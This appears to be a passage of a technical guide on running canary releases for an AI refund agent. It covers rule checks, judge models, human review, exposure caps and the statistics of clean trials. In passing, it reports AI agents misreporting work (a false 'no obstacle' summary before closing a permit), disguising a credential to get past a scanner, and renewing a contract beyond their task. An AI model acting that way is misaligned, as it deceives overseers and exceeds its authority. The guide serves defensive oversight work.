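Deterministic checks are by far the fastest. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, whereas a language model takes seconds to respond. Their program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all 6 were database queries that contained the same kind of "or" condition as a known attack. A team can fix a mistake like that permanently. However, the attacks came from known categories, so the test doesn't show how the program would handle new kinds of attack.

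A judge can run before or after an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that examines each tool call before it runs, in place of a prompt to the user. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents runs afterward and, according to SecurityBrief, reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion. If the refund candidate broke a rule 10 minutes into a 20-minute task, such a monitor might not flag it until 40 minutes later, and by then the shop would have admitted about 28 more tasks. That delay is tolerable for a rude message, but a leak of customer addresses needs a faster detector.

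A judge model can review the whole task. In one scenario built by Jia and colleagues, an agent handles a building permit whose fire-safety inspection is still pending. The agent reads the record showing this, writes a summary claiming it found no obstacle, and then closes the permit. The environment flagged a forbidden call only at the last step, whereas a judge that had read the record could have flagged the false summary. Across all scenarios, the environment's flag for unsafe tool calls agreed with each of four judges in roughly 81% to 85% of runs. The flag tended to miss failures to accept supervision, which often involve no forbidden tool. The judges mostly agreed with one another in more than 85% of runs, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because models may make the same mistakes.

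OpenAI began judging whole sequences of actions after its long-running model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner, because each step can look acceptable when the sequence is not. When the company replayed tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases it missed to be of low severity. The company hasn't published rates for the replay.

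#### How many alarms would be false?

The website gu-log (2026) reports error rates for Anthropic's two-stage classifier. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but increased misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

Suppose the refund candidate makes 5 tool calls per task, or 5,000 a day, and 5 of those calls are real violations. At the full system's rates, the shop would get about 4 true alarms and 20 false ones a day. Violations are so rare that five out of six alarms would be wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.4%. If each alarm stopped admissions, the canary would stop about once an hour. With the first stage alone, the shop would get more than 400 false alarms a day.

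For this reason, a single alarm from a judge should normally go to a person, while a cluster of alarms should stop admissions automatically. At the full system's rate, 200 tasks would produce about 4 false alarms, so a threshold of 10 suspected cases allows for some chance variation. These rates may not hold in other settings. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of the same product on tasks such as cleaning up code branches and restarting services. The product missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the others. This was partly because only 160 of the 253 actions reached the third tier of checks, but the miss rate among those was still 70.3%. The test was designed to be difficult, and another language model supplied most of the labels, which people verified. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81%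 supports AGO's rule of testing a judge in each new domain before it can block anything.

People are an unreliable fallback if they have to approve everything. According to the website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In normal use, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when a decision is less routine. The shop should therefore reserve staff review for the 20 or so alarms a day and for important approvals, such as the 50 large refunds.

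A person can also review an action before it happens. AEGIS holds a high-risk call and fully pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer decides. If nobody answers in time, the shop should treat the call as refused, because otherwise high-risk calls would go through unreviewed whenever reviewers were busy.

These differences suggest that deterministic checks should enforce every hard gate that code can decide, and should stop admissions without needing approval. Judges should look for harms that nobody can write a rule for, and people should settle doubtful cases. OpenAI's guide and Lonkar's framework both rule out relying on a reviewing model alone to prevent an unacceptable action.

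### How precise are fixed rules?

Reddy and colleagues tested deterministic checks on an agent's actions in a simulated airline, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Before each change to the database, four checks read the proposed call and the current data, then allow the call or reject it with a reason. The checks use no language model and can't change anything themselves. With GPT-4o mini as the agent and 5 runs of each of 50 tasks, the checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain.

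They then audited five candidate rules, including the four above, by comparing each blocked call with a reference solution to the task. A block counted as correct if the reference solution didn't include the call, and as false if it did. *Precision* is the share of blocks that were correct.

| Rule | Blocks | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
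| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Respect the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Restrictions on basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The baggage rule would have been useless as a stop trigger, because 40 of the 42 times it halted the canary would have been for changes the agent was supposed to make. The five rules together were right in 257 of 320 cases, about 80%, so an audit of only the total would have missed the problem with the baggage rule.

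The cancellation rule's 100% precision also calls for caution. The 161 blocks are not independent tests, because they came from repeated runs of the same tasks, and the rules were written with those tasks at hand. The scoring is also generous, because it counts a block as correct even when the policy permitted the call, as long as the reference solution did not need it. And precision covers only the calls that a rule blocked, so a rule could miss most violations and still score 100%.

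A correct block also doesn't always help the agent finish its task. Of the five rules, the cancellation rule was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger rule raised the success rate, even though all nine of its blocks were correct. That is no reason to drop the rule from a safety gate, because the purpose is to prevent the forbidden change.

### Why a deterministic rule can still be wrong

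A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same call and data, so if the programmer has misunderstood the policy, it repeats the same error every time. Reddy and colleagues found such an error in checks they wrote for a simulated shop. The checks blocked corrected requests that the shop's own tools would have accepted. In the refund agent, a programmer might apply the policy's $50 refund threshold to the value of the order. The check would then require approval for a $20 refund on a $200 order.

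A correctly written rule can fail because its data is wrong or late. Suppose a member of staff approves the $80 refund at 10:07, but the approval takes three minutes to reach the database. The candidate pays the refund at 10:08, and at 10:09 the comparison program finds no approval and raises a false alarm.

Some policies can't be reduced to a condition on the data. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay that supplier, and the amount is within its limit, so every check on the payment passes. But renewing the subscription commits the company to a new contract, which was never part of the task. The refund agent would do something similar if it paid a customer $45 for a complaint about the website. The amount is too small to need approval, but no order went wrong, and the shop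 never asked the agent to hand out compensation.

The easiest way to find a faulty rule is to test it on the incumbent's traffic before the canary starts. The shop can run each new rule on a day of the incumbent's 19,000 tasks, log its alarms in a report instead of letting them trigger a stop, and have staff check a sample of the alarms. Staff would spot a fault like the one in the baggage rule within hours. This test is a poor check on whether a rule catches violations that only the candidate commits, so the shop should also run the rule on invented violations and confirm that it catches them.

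### Handling a suspected false alarm

The late approval means that the alarm may be false, and a member of staff insists that the refund was fine. The release team should still stop the candidate while someone checks, because stopping it wrongly does much less harm than letting it run wrongly. An hour's stop sends about 42 tasks to the incumbent, which would have handled them anyway without the canary. If the alarm is true, letting the candidate run for that hour exposes about 42 more customers to an agent that pays refunds without approval.

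Admissions therefore stay stopped during the investigation. OpenAI's guide recommends telling operators which control fired and what would justify an exception. Here, an exception requires an approval for the right order and amount, timestamped before 10:08, from a system that the candidate can't write to. Someone with the authority to lift the stop, preferably from outside the release team, collects the task's log entries and looks for that approval. An explanation from the candidate doesn't count, since an agent that broke the rule by mistake may also mistakenly report that it had approval. If no such approval is found, the shop treats the alarm as true.

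OpenAI's monitor for long-running models similarly pauses the session before asking the user to examine it. The user may let the model continue if the alarm was false, but resuming a canary also requires fixing the cause of the false alarm, or the same alarm will recur. Staff who have dismissed 40 false alarms are likely to dismiss the next one even if it is real, as 2 of the baggage rule's 42 alarms were.

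The fix for a false alarm should change only what caused it. For late approvals, the comparison program could wait three minutes before raising an alarm, but the shop would admit two or three more tasks in that time. A better fix is to record staff approvals in the database before the candidate receives them, which removes the false alarm without delaying real ones. Either way, the shop reruns the repaired detector on its collection of known violations to check that it still catches them, and records the false alarm and the reason for dismissing it.

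The canary can then resume where it left off if the shop repaired a program that only monitors, because the candidate is unchanged. Changing the permission check alters what the candidate can do, which makes it a new candidate that can't continue the old canary.

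## How much exposure should a canary be allowed?

Detectors can fail or raise the alarm late, so the shop also needs an exposure cap that applies even without an alarm. Giving the canary 5% of traffic doesn't cap its total exposure, which keeps growing as long as the canary runs.

### A percentage is a rate

Five percent of the shop's traffic is 1,000 tasks a day, so a 5% canary that runs for a week exposes 7,000 tasks. The payment service allows at most $100 per task, so the candidate could pay out up to $100,000 in a day and $700,000 in a week, although the percentage is still 5%. Exposure also rises with demand. If refund requests double after a holiday, 5% becomes 2,000 tasks a day.

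For ordinary web services, it can be enough to keep the canary's share of traffic small. Google measures a canary's risk against an error budget, which is the amount of failure a service's reliability target allows. Suppose a service has a target of 99.9% successful requests and achieves 99.95%. It could send 0.05% of its traffic to a canary indefinitely and still meet its target, even if all of those requests failed. This works because the budget renews and a failed request does little lasting harm. A budget for disclosed home addresses wouldn't renew in any useful sense, because the addresses disclosed last month would still be exposed.

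An exposure cap that resets every day limits daily exposure but not the total. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated limits on the combined losses that a group of agents can cause. When the limit reset at the start of each of three periods, 72% of a campaign spread across those periods got through. A canary's exposure cap should cover the whole trial and reset only when someone authorizes a new one.

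### What a team can cap

Exposure can also be measured in units other than tasks. Lonkar suggests limiting tools, calls and data, as well as the users or client organizations exposed, the running time and the resources used. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computing clusters, gives each agent and each session a budget for tool calls, changes per time window, model usage and spending. The table gives example caps in these units for the refund agent.

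| Unit | Example cap | What the cap prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Total tasks | 200 for the whole canary | A fault that nobody detects spreading for weeks |
| Simultaneous tasks | 15 | A sudden rush of requests putting 100 tasks in progress before anyone can react |
| Customers | 1 task per customer | One customer with a trick for obtaining refunds using it 50 times |
| Tools | Read orders, send messages, request refunds | The candidate changing a delivery address |
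| Data domains | The task's own order | One bad search exposing thousands of records |
| Irreversible actions | 1 payment and 5 messages per task | A loop that sends the same customer 300 emails |
| Money | $100 per task, $20,000 in total | Many permitted refunds adding up to an intolerable loss |
| Time | 7 days | A forgotten canary running on with out-of-date monitoring |

The shop needs several of these caps at once, because limiting exposure in one unit may leave it unlimited in another. A cap of 200 tasks does little for privacy if a single task can search the whole customer database.

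### From tolerable loss to a number of tasks

To set the cap on total tasks, the shop divides the loss it can tolerate by the most that one task can lose:

maximum tasks = tolerable loss ÷ enforced worst loss per task

If the shop can tolerate losing $20,000 and the payment service pays out at most $100 per task, the cap is 20,000 ÷ 100 = 200 tasks. At 1,000 tasks a day, the candidate would reach the cap in just under five hours. Even on Google's schedule of tenfold daily increases, it would reach the cap during the second day, after 20 tasks on the first day and 180 of the 200 scheduled for the second.

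Dividing by the maximum loss per task gives a safe number of tasks only if that maximum is enforced. The candidate is supposed to get approval for any refund above $50, but the payment service doesn't enforce that rule. If a team divided by $50 and allowed 400 tasks, a candidate that ignored the rule could lose $40,000. The $100 figure must also cover every way a task can lose money. If the candidate could issue gift vouchers through another system, a task could cost more than $100 without exceeding the payment service's limit. The calculation also fails if one task can damage another, as can happen when tasks share a memory.

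Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that don't share a unit, since data exposure and reputational damage don't convert into money the way a refund does. For customer records, the shop could decide how many customers' data it is prepared to put at risk and have the database restrict each task to one customer's order. Then 200 tasks would expose at most 200 customers. Without an enforced limit per task, the formula has no denominator, and even a single task could exceed the budget.

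#### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The calculation assumes that all 200 tasks go wrong and that each loses the full $100, which is very unlikely. If the shop believed that at most 1% of tasks would go wrong, it could allow 20,000 tasks for the same expected loss. Google starts from a failure rate of 100% in its planning model, but suggests that teams with records of past canaries use typical failure rates instead.

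That is reasonable advice for slow responses and failed requests, but it has two weaknesses for hard gates. First, the 1% is an assumption about the candidate, and the canary is meant to test such assumptions. Second, failures tend to come together because every task runs the same model with the same prompt. Mohammadi examined published runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in material that agents read. A single planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of runs on average, across different tasks. Those attacks were staged, so 84% is not an estimate for ordinary work, but the result shows that a single cause can affect most of a canary at once.

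#### Making room for 3,000 tasks

Suppose the shop wants to observe 3,000 tasks, because 200 tasks without a violation can rule out only fairly common violations. If its tolerable loss stays at $20,000, it must limit the loss per task to $20,000 ÷ 3,000, or about $6.67.

It could lower the candidate's payment limit to $6.67, but then the canary would test an agent that can refund a phone case but not a lamp. It could instead let the candidate only recommend payments and have staff make them. That would bring the loss close to zero if staff checked each case, but they may stop checking after the first few hundred.

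A third option is to allow refunds of up to $100 each but cap the total at $20,000. Over 3,000 tasks, the average loss is then at most $6.67 per task. But the payment service can't distinguish correct refunds from wrong ones, so every refund counts toward the cap. If payouts averaged $20 per task, counting declined requests as zero, the canary would reach the cap after 1,000 tasks.

The shop could run more tasks on the same budget by charging only what it wouldn't recover, which Mohammadi calls the residual loss. If it expected to recover half of any wrongly paid refund, it would charge $50 for a $100 payment, and the original cap would rise from 200 tasks to 400. But these estimates can be badly wrong. In the simulation, the charges assumed that about three quarters of each loss was recoverable on average and included a margin for bad luck. When a shared event cut average recovery to one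 quarter, actual losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the accounts still showed no problem. Charging too much is safer because it only ends the canary early.

### Why limits on single tasks don't add up

The cap on total exposure needs to be enforced separately, because agents can exceed it together even when every action passes its own check. In Mohammadi's main simulation, 50 purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in total. A price alert then gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the group exceeded the total limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget, charged before each order, kept every run within the limit.

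The payment service should reserve each payment against the limit before it considers the next request. Suppose the refund candidate has paid out $19,940 of a $20,000 limit and two tasks each request $60 at the same moment. If the service reads the total, approves both requests and adds them up afterwards, the total becomes $20,060. If it reserves $60 for the first task before considering the second, it refuses the second. The controller should likewise count each task on admission, toward one total that all servers share, because counting only finished tasks would give 200 while about 14 more were in progress.

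Hard limits block or delay some work. In the simulation, a budget equal to the tolerable loss let through all routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders that followed it, and later work had to wait once the agents had used up the budget. A canary mostly avoids this problem because the incumbent can take the tasks that the candidate isn't allowed to do. If the shop wants more data, Mohammadi's design suggests that it can get it safely by having a person with authority grant a separate, recorded allowance. The original cap stays in place, because raising it would hide the extra exposure.

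Mohammadi's figures come from invented demand and loss distributions, and nobody has run the system with live agents. The multiples of 2.4 and 48 depend on those inputs, but 50 agents with a $50,000 limit each can spend $2.5 million in a single round of orders regardless.

### Permissions limit exposure too

A team can also reduce exposure by limiting what the agent may do in each task. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sorts tools into four tiers. In live systems, an agent may read freely and may propose changes for a person to review. It needs approval to make a change itself, and it may not delete anything. Each approval covers one exact call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. In a development environment, where mistakes do little harm, the same agent may make changes without approval.

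The shop could start its candidate in the second tier, with permission to recommend refunds but not to request them. A later move to a higher tier increases exposure even if the candidate's share of traffic stays at 5%. The move also requires a new canary, as does any change of permissions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) combines permissions and budgets in one rule. Infrastructure staff give every resource *r* a damage score between 0 and 1. An agent can then affect only the resources that satisfy both conditions:

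- the resource lies within the agent's permissions
- blast(*r*) ≤ β_max − β_consumed, meaning that the damage score fits within what remains of the agent's budget

The system counts each action against the budget before the action runs. An agent that has used 0.7 of a budget of 1 can still reach a resource with a score of 0.2, but not one with a score of 0.5, even if its permissions include both. A sub-agent starts with whatever the agent that created it has already used, and its ceiling can't be higher than that agent's. A refund candidate therefore couldn't escape its cap by splitting a job among sub-agents. The guarantee depends on accurate scores, so a team that scored the customer database at 0.1 would get little protection.

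*The CASE Framework* (2026) adapts Google's error budget to agents. Invented actions, policy breaches, cost overruns and actions outside the agent's permitted scope all count against one budget, and the agent loses autonomy as the budget shrinks. A shared budget suits soft metrics, but an agent that rarely overspends could take a few out-of-scope actions without using it up, so the refund shop should leave hard-gate violations out of the budget.

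Tighter permissions also make the trial less informative. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its task. In a canary, the candidate must also be able to fail in the ways that matter after release. If an agent can only recommend refunds, the trial may reveal poor judgment about amounts but not whether the agent would pay without approval.

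### Exposure after the first violation

A stop trigger doesn't return exposure to zero at the moment of the violation. Suppose the candidate pays an unapproved refund and the detector needs 30 minutes to notice. The shop admits about 42 tasks an hour, so about 21 more customers reach the candidate in that time. About 14 tasks, including the one at fault, were already running when the violation happened. In general:

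tasks exposed = admission rate × (detection delay + task length)

For the refund agent, this is 42 tasks per hour × (0.5 + 0.33) hours, or about 35 tasks. At $100 each, the loss could reach $3,500. The actual loss would be lower, since some of the running tasks have already made their payment. The table shows how the total grows with the delay if nothing else limits it.

| Detection delay | Tasks admitted during the delay | Tasks already running | Most they could pay out |
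|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 14 | $1,500 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 14 | $3,500 |
| 4 hours | 167 | 14 | $18,100 |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 14 | $101,400 |

With a one-minute delay, nearly all of the exposure comes from tasks already running, so a faster detector would hardly help. If the delay is a day, the cap limits the exposure. No new tasks are admitted after 200, and the candidate can't pay out more than $20,000, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

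The stop limits the loss only if the detectors work, so the shop also needs the cap in case they fail. With only a cap, the shop could lose the full $20,000 even though the first unapproved refund had already shown that the candidate was unfit.

Mohammadi simulated a stop without a cap, using a circuit breaker that halted all purchasing once observed losses reached a limit. With instant detection, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. With a delay of 50 time steps, they ended at 2.2 times the limit, only slightly below the 2.4 times recorded with no overall control. The rush of orders lasted 50 steps, so most of the losses had already occurred when the breaker tripped.

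The traffic percentage still matters because it sets how many tasks arrive while a detector is working. If the shop sends the candidate 1% of traffic, or 200 tasks a day, a 30-minute delay exposes about 7 tasks and $700. The cap of 200 then lasts a full day, which also gives a fairer sample. A canary that uses up its cap in five hours might run entirely overnight, and Google warns that some faults appear only under heavy load. However, at the lower rate the shop waits 24 hours for the same number of tasks.

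### Letting results set the pace

A fixed cap settles how far a canary may go, but not how fast it should get there. Most companies choose their stages by rule of thumb. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, proposed an algorithm that calculates the size of each stage from the results so far. It takes two inputs:

- a budget *B*, the total harm that the company will accept from the trial
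- a risk tolerance δ, the probability with which the trial may exceed that budget

The harm is the total difference between how the customers who received the new version fared and how they would have fared with the old one. The second outcome is unobservable, so the algorithm estimates it from the customers who kept the old version.

The algorithm first divides the tolerance among the stages. If stage *t* may exhaust the budget with probability Δ_t, the chance of getting through every stage is the product of the terms (1 − Δ_t), and this product must be at least 1 − δ. For an equal split over *T* stages, each stage gets

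Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

A tolerance of 5% over four stages allows 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.27%, per stage. This is slightly more than a quarter of 5% because a trial can exhaust its budget in the fourth stage only if it got through the first three.

Each stage then follows the same steps:

1. The algorithm starts from a belief about the average result under each version and how uncertain that average is.
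2. It updates the belief with the results of earlier stages. The more customers it has observed, the less the starting belief counts. (Statisticians call the updated belief the posterior.)
3. It predicts the range of total harm for each possible stage size.
4. It chooses the largest size for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within that stage's tolerance, up to half of all customers.
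5. If no size qualifies, it assigns nobody to the new version.

Suppose the refund shop applies this to a soft metric, the average amount refunded per task. It will accept $2,000 of extra refunds, with a 5% tolerance over four stages. It knows the incumbent's average well and expects the candidate's to be the same, with a standard deviation of $5. Individual refunds have a standard deviation of about $21. With these illustrative figures, the first stage is about 160 tasks. If the candidate's average matches the incumbent's in that stage, the second stage grows to about 390 tasks. If the candidate refunds $5 more per task, it has already used about $800 of the budget and will probably keep overspending, so the second stage shrinks to about 70.

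The team can also hold back part of the budget for later stages. In simulations of an update that was harmful at first and then improved, this made the overall expansion faster because enough budget was left when the improvement came.

#### How well did it work?

The NeurIPS version of *Balance Risk and Reward* reports 5,000 simulated trials for each of five situations. Each trial had ten stages of 500 customers and a 5% tolerance for exceeding its budget. In four situations, the average effect stayed constant while the type of outcome varied, such as yes-or-no results or results with frequent extreme values. Between 1.22% and 1.52% of these trials exceeded the budget. In the fifth situation, the new version got worse at every stage, and 18.28% of trials exceeded the budget because the algorithm predicts each stage from earlier ones, which had better results.

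Li and colleagues also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn. For privacy reasons they had only summary statistics, so they simulated the individual results. LinkedIn's staff had chosen the schedule by judgment, and it roughly matched one that the algorithm produced with some budget held back. This mildly supports the algorithm as a description of sensible practice, but it does not test safety, because the new version did at least as well as the old one at every stage. The averages never differed by more than 0.0011 on a measure of about 0.4.

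### Why average effects fit severe violations poorly

The algorithm suits changes like those in the LinkedIn figures, where an average over many customers shifts slightly. It works less well for rare, severe violations. Suppose the refund candidate shows a customer someone else's address in one task out of 1,000, and the shop puts the cost of each disclosure at $10,000 (both figures are illustrative). A first stage of 160 tasks has an 85% chance of producing no disclosures. If none occurs, the results look ordinary, the algorithm's estimate becomes more certain, and it proposes about 390 tasks for the next stage. The chance of at least one disclosure in that stage is about 32%, compared with the 1.27% that the stage is supposed to allow, and a single disclosure costs five times the whole budget.

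The guarantee fails here because it depends on earlier stages predicting both the average and the variability of later ones, and a violation that hasn't happened yet affects neither estimate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden drop in results or a surge in variability can undermine the guarantee.

A second problem is that the algorithm measures harm by adding up gains and losses. If the candidate saves $1 on each of 1,000 refunds, the algorithm allows it to issue $1,000 in unapproved refunds, while a hard gate would allow none. The method also assumes that one customer's treatment doesn't affect another's, which may not hold if the agent shares memory across customers.

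An appendix to the 2023 preprint describes a more cautious variant that allows other definitions of harm, such as the worst result across several measures. It replaces the bell curve with Cantelli's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At a tolerance of 1.27%, the budget has to cover about 8.8 standard deviations of the predicted loss, compared with 2.2 under the bell curve, so the stages become much smaller. But the standard deviation still comes from a model fitted to past results, so the variant also can't account for events that haven't occurred. Li and colleagues report no numerical results for it.

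The shop can still use the algorithm to pace the rollout on soft metrics, as long as the fixed cap overrides it. If the first stage used 160 of the 200 permitted tasks and the algorithm proposes 390 for the second, the shop admits only the remaining 40.

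## What does a canary without violations show?

If the refund candidate reaches its cap of 200 tasks and the detectors have found no violation of a hard gate, the shop can rule out frequent violations. The candidate could still break a rule once in 1,000 tasks, which would mean about 20 violations a day at full release.

### The chance of missing a violation

Let *p* be the probability that a task involves a violation. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every task and that the outcome of one task has no bearing on the others. Each task is clean with probability 1 − p, so all *n* tasks are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

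1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a violation rate of 0.1% and 200 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one violation is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Roughly four out of five such canaries would end without a violation. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and longer canaries, with the shop's illustrative volume of 20,000 tasks a day at full release.

| True violation rate | Violations at full release | Seen in 200 tasks | Seen in 1,000 tasks | Seen in 3,000 tasks |
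|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 a day | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 20 a day | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 2 a day | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 1 every 5 days | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

Even a candidate with a 1% violation rate can complete a canary without violations. If it pays an unapproved refund in 1% of tasks, it has a 13% chance of completing 200 tasks without paying one.

### From a clean result to an upper bound

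The shop doesn't know *p*, so it has to reason backwards from the clean result and work out how high *p* could be before 200 clean tasks in a row would be surprising. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had at most a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 tasks this is 1.49%, or almost 300 violations a day at full release.

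The bound is about 3/n when *p* is small, an approximation called the *rule of three* that is accurate enough for most purposes. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 observations, but even at 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact answer of 14%.

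Doctors know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An established contrast medium for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new medium is given to 167 patients, and none of them has a serious reaction. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old medium. If the new medium were just as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a serious reaction.

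Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation the method of choice based on one series.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many trials. If the true rate were 1.49%, one canary in 20 would show no violations, and the shop would wrongly conclude that the rate was lower. The 95% isn't the probability that this candidate's rate is below 1.49%, which also depends on how likely the candidate was to be bad before the canary ran. A shop that wants more certainty can use 99%, which changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6 and raises the bound for 200 tasks to 2.3%.

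To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 clean tasks, fifteen times as many as its loss budget allows. Suppose the shop instead wants 95% confidence that a full release would disclose a customer's address less than once a month on average. A month of full traffic is 600,000 tasks, so the shop would need 1.8 million clean ones, which would take three months at full traffic or five years in a 5% canary. At any traffic volume, showing with this confidence that a violation happens less than once per period on average takes about three periods of full traffic without one.

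### What a clean result is still worth

A clean canary still provides some evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the value of a clean result by how far it should change the odds between two possible violation rates. A run of 520 clean test prompts multiplies the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 0.07, and the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77. By the same formula, the shop's 200 clean tasks multiply the first odds by 0.37 and the second by only 0.90.

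Kaur also calculates when this kind of testing stops being useful. If a team can run 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of a given violation rate against half that rate once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that teams need another kind of evidence to establish safety against such rare harms. For the refund shop, that evidence could be a database that doesn't return another customer's record, which limits disclosures regardless of how many clean tasks the shop has seen.

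Winkler and colleagues also object to the rule of three, arguing that it ignores what people already know. In the contrast-agent example, suppose doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and were 95% sure before the trial that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, far less than the rule's 1.8%. Supposedly neutral starting beliefs don't determine a single bound, because different ones in common use give bounds from near zero to 1.8%.

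They also show that a cautious upper bound can be dangerous as an input to another calculation, because it can make a problem look less likely. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using their own estimate of the rate. A shop could make the same mistake if a detector had never raised a false alarm and the shop dismissed its first alarm after using the upper bound as the false-alarm rate.

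So the shop shouldn't use 1.49% as its best guess of the violation rate, but it should still base a hard gate on the bound. Both contrast-agent calculations use the same patients, so the difference between 1.8% and 0.11% comes entirely from the starting belief. The equivalent belief for the shop would be that the candidate resembles the incumbent, which is the assumption the canary is meant to test. That assumption can be very wrong, as in Commey's experiment, where a small prompt edit made one model perform much worse.

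### When tasks are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each task's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose the shop drops its limit of one task per customer and gets its 3,000 tasks from 100 small businesses, 30 from each. If one business writes its order numbers in an unusual format that the candidate mishandles, several of its tasks may go wrong for that reason. If the format is ordinary, all 30 tasks may be free of violations because they share it, so the later tasks add little evidence beyond the first.

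Statisticians describe this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two tasks from the same customer are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all of a customer's tasks turn out the same way. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the *design effect*, for clusters of *m* observations each:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

The effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by the design effect. With 30 tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes for the same customer, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9, so 3,000 tasks are equivalent to about 769 independent ones. This raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.39%. At full release, that means at most 78 violations a day instead of 20.

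The design effect was developed for averages, and it is a cautious correction when no violations have been observed. The figure of 769 fits a pattern in which each affected customer has about four violations. The shop then has roughly a quarter as many chances to come across an affected customer as it would if the same violations were spread across different customers. Other patterns with the same correlation leave the shop with somewhat more information.

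Choosing the correlation, ρ, is the larger difficulty. According to the same article, which is about groups of students, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the 3,000 tasks provide only as much information as 441 independent ones. As ρ approaches 1, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters, according to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*. The shop would then have effectively 100 observations and a bound of 3%.

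A canary without violations can't be used to estimate the correlation, because its outcomes are all identical. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language model tests whose questions come in groups. The formula uses the differences between scores, so it works well when some answers are right and some wrong, but it wrongly gives an uncertainty of zero for a canary with no violations. The shop has to estimate the correlation from the incumbent's past violations or choose a cautious value.

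Keeping to one task per customer is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Tasks from different customers can still be linked, since a product recall could bring in 40 nearly identical requests in an afternoon, and a shared memory can spread one bad note across many customers. Lonkar advises choosing the unit of sampling (user, session or environment) to match the dependence between tasks.

Published safety results have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of challenges, with 30 attempts at each. In the report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge. None of these numbers can be used directly as *n* in the rule of three.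 The paper also warns that a reported 0% may not mean zero events if the report omits the denominator or the rounding. On a dashboard that rounds to whole percentages, 4 violations in 1,000 tasks would appear as 0%.

### What more of the same traffic cannot reveal

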